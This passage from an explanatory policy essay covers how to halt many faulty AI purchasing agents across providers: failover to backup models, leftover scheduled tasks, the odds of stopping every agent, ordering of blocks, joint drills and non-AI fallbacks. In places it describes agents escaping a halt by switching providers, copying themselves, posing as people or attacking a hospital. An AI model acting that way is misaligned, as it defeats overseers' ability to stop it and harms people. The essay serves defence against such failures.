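The third step is easy to overlook. Suppose firm B's program places a standard order whenever the agent has been silent for six hours, so that no factory runs out of bolts. Halting a thousand agents would trigger a thousand orders six hours later, possibly after the responders had gone home.

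Other agents can also act on outdated information. Before the halt, the purchasing agent may have told a supplier's agent to expect an order for 10,000 bolts every week. The supplier's agent keeps planning production for orders that will not come, while the manufacturer's warehouse agent makes room for the deliveries. Neither agent is faulty, so neither would appear on a list of agents to stop. Their owners need to be told that the purchasing agent has stopped and when to stop relying on its messages.

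Lu's procedure is much harder to follow across several companies, because nobody has the complete record. The manufacturer may know that its agent hired a sub-agent, but only the sub-agent's operator knows what that sub-agent has scheduled. Lu warns that incomplete records make it harder to stop only the affected work, so a shutdown may interrupt unrelated tasks. A shutdown also may not undo a change the agent has already made to another organisation's system.

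A checker can often confirm that a process has ended without understanding the task it was performing. Lu calls this advantage of verification solve-verify asymmetry. Payment companies could report whether the agent had any pending payments, and cloud companies could report whether its program was running, without knowing why it was ordering so many bolts.

In a partial halt, the checker also has to distinguish agents that have stopped from agents that have switched providers. If firm A reports that requests from B's program have stopped, while D reports ten times as many as the day before, the agents have probably switched to D. Responders should ask for figures from both the providers that have stopped and those still running. Lu advises against delaying an urgent shutdown to check first, and recommends checking afterward.

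### The odds of a complete halt

A halt that depends on many parties can fail even when each party is reliable. If ten providers must all act, and each has an independent 95% chance of acting in time, the chance that all ten do so is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

A single agent is easier to stop if it has several stop points and any one of them is enough. For the purchasing agent, these might be its payment account, its server and its agent program. With three such points, each independently 80% reliable, the chance that at least one works is:

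1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%

Having three fairly unreliable ways to stop an agent, any one of which is enough, can therefore work better than relying on ten reliable companies that all have to act. But across a thousand agents, a 99.2% success rate would leave an average of eight running, and the chance of stopping all thousand would be about 0.03%.

If a halt stops 992 of a thousand agents, whether the other eight matter depends on what they can do. A faulty purchasing agent spends about €200,000 an hour, so the halt would be very successful, cutting the spending from about €200 million an hour to €1.6 million. But if the agents can copy themselves, one left running might be enough to restart the emergency. Colgan and colleagues believe that some agents can already move quickly to almost any device.

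Using both approaches improves the odds. Suppose that when a provider fails to act, payment companies stop that provider's agents 80% of the time. The chance that any one provider's agents keep running falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of stopping the agents of all ten providers rises from 60% to 90%. Without the payment companies, every provider would have to be 99% reliable to match that.

All these figures assume the failures are unrelated. If all three of the purchasing agent's stop points needed the manufacturer's consent, and the manufacturer didn't answer the phone 10% of the time, the chance of stopping the agent would fall from 99.2% to about 89%.

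### Stopping the backup first

Responders can prevent some failover by choosing the order in which companies act. If they know that the purchasing agent uses firm D as a backup, they can ask D to block B's program before they ask A. D's block interrupts nothing because the agent has not yet sent D any requests. When A then blocks the program too, the agent has no backup to switch to.

With many deployers, each provider is probably the main provider for some agents and a backup for others. Providers could prepare their blocks separately and switch them on at the same moment, say 14:00 UTC, but everyone would then have to wait for the slowest company. During an hour's wait, a thousand faulty purchasing agents would spend about another €200 million.

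Payment companies could cover that hour by holding the agents' payments. A sensible order would be to hold payments first, then disable tasks that start when an agent falls silent, block the main and backup models together, and finally stop the servers. Responders would look for leftover work throughout. Perez makes a similar point about chemical plants, where operators must follow a set sequence because a sudden stop can cause an explosion or a toxic release. But if an agent were attacking a hospital, responders would have to use whichever stop point they could reach.

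### Practising together

A company that tests only its own switch cannot find out whether its agents move somewhere else. In a joint drill, several companies could try to stop a harmless test agent that has a backup model, a sub-agent and a one-euro payment scheduled for the next morning. The companies would pass if they stopped every part of the agent within the agreed time and the payment was never made.

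If ten companies were each 95% reliable, at least one would fail in about 40% of drills. Organisers should expect this and publish what went wrong, because companies that fear embarrassment may ask for an easier test.

A single case suggests that reminders can help. After the man's death on the escalator near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign urging riders to use the stop buttons. Perez reports that when the same escalator trapped another person in July 2026, somebody used the stop button within about two minutes. However, the publicity about the man's death may have mattered more than the campaign.

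Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but Perez cites research showing that they do so only about 3% of the time. Pilots train regularly, so practice alone may not overcome people's reluctance to interrupt something that seems likely to work out. Companies would also need a rule for when to stop, such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm.

Congress could encourage joint drills through the Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members introduced in September. The bill would have NIST develop standards and best practices for controlling agents (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*). These could include a common drill, but a standard alone would not oblige foreign providers to take part.

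### Blocking agents where they arrive

A bank or shop can refuse agents that an order to a model provider wouldn't reach, including those that use foreign or open-weight models. Some companies are already refusing agents for their own reasons. The Record reported on November 12 that United Airlines, citing cyber threats, would block customers from using AI agents.

Receiving services are a good second line of defence against failover, but they are less useful against an agent that pretends to be a person and almost useless against one that breaks in. Refusing every agent that asked to make a payment would not have kept the attacker out of the Korean banks.

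A general block also stops agents that are working properly. In an emergency, services could refuse only actions that are hard to undo. For example, an airline could let agents look up flights but require a person to confirm a purchase.

### Keeping essential services going without AI

A second AI provider protects a hospital if the first has a technical fault. It offers less protection when a halt is ordered, because the order may cover both providers. Using many vendors can also make the emergency harder to end if one of the hospital's own agents is faulty and keeps switching between vendors. A fallback that needs no AI avoids both problems.

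Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption. The rules would differ by sector, and could require hospitals to keep assessing patients' urgency, banks to keep authorising payments and utilities to keep water flowing. Existing US rules on hospital data, the power grid and banks require plans for emergencies and recovery, but Perez finds that none requires organisations to be able to provide their services without AI.

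The manufacturer's fallback could be as simple as a clerk who orders 10,000 bolts whenever stocks fall below a fixed level. The clerk would need to see the stock figures without going through the agent, and would need an up-to-date copy of the supplier list stored where the agent could not change it. Perez recommends keeping offline copies of essential records and regularly testing that people can restore them.

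Equipment that can injure people also needs a manual stop. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. A clearly marked switch on the oven would let the child turn it off even if the agent's owner and every company behind the agent were unreachable.

These fallbacks cost money, and staff forget procedures they never use. A hospital could find out how long it would manage without its AI systems by switching them off for an afternoon, preferably when it has few patients.
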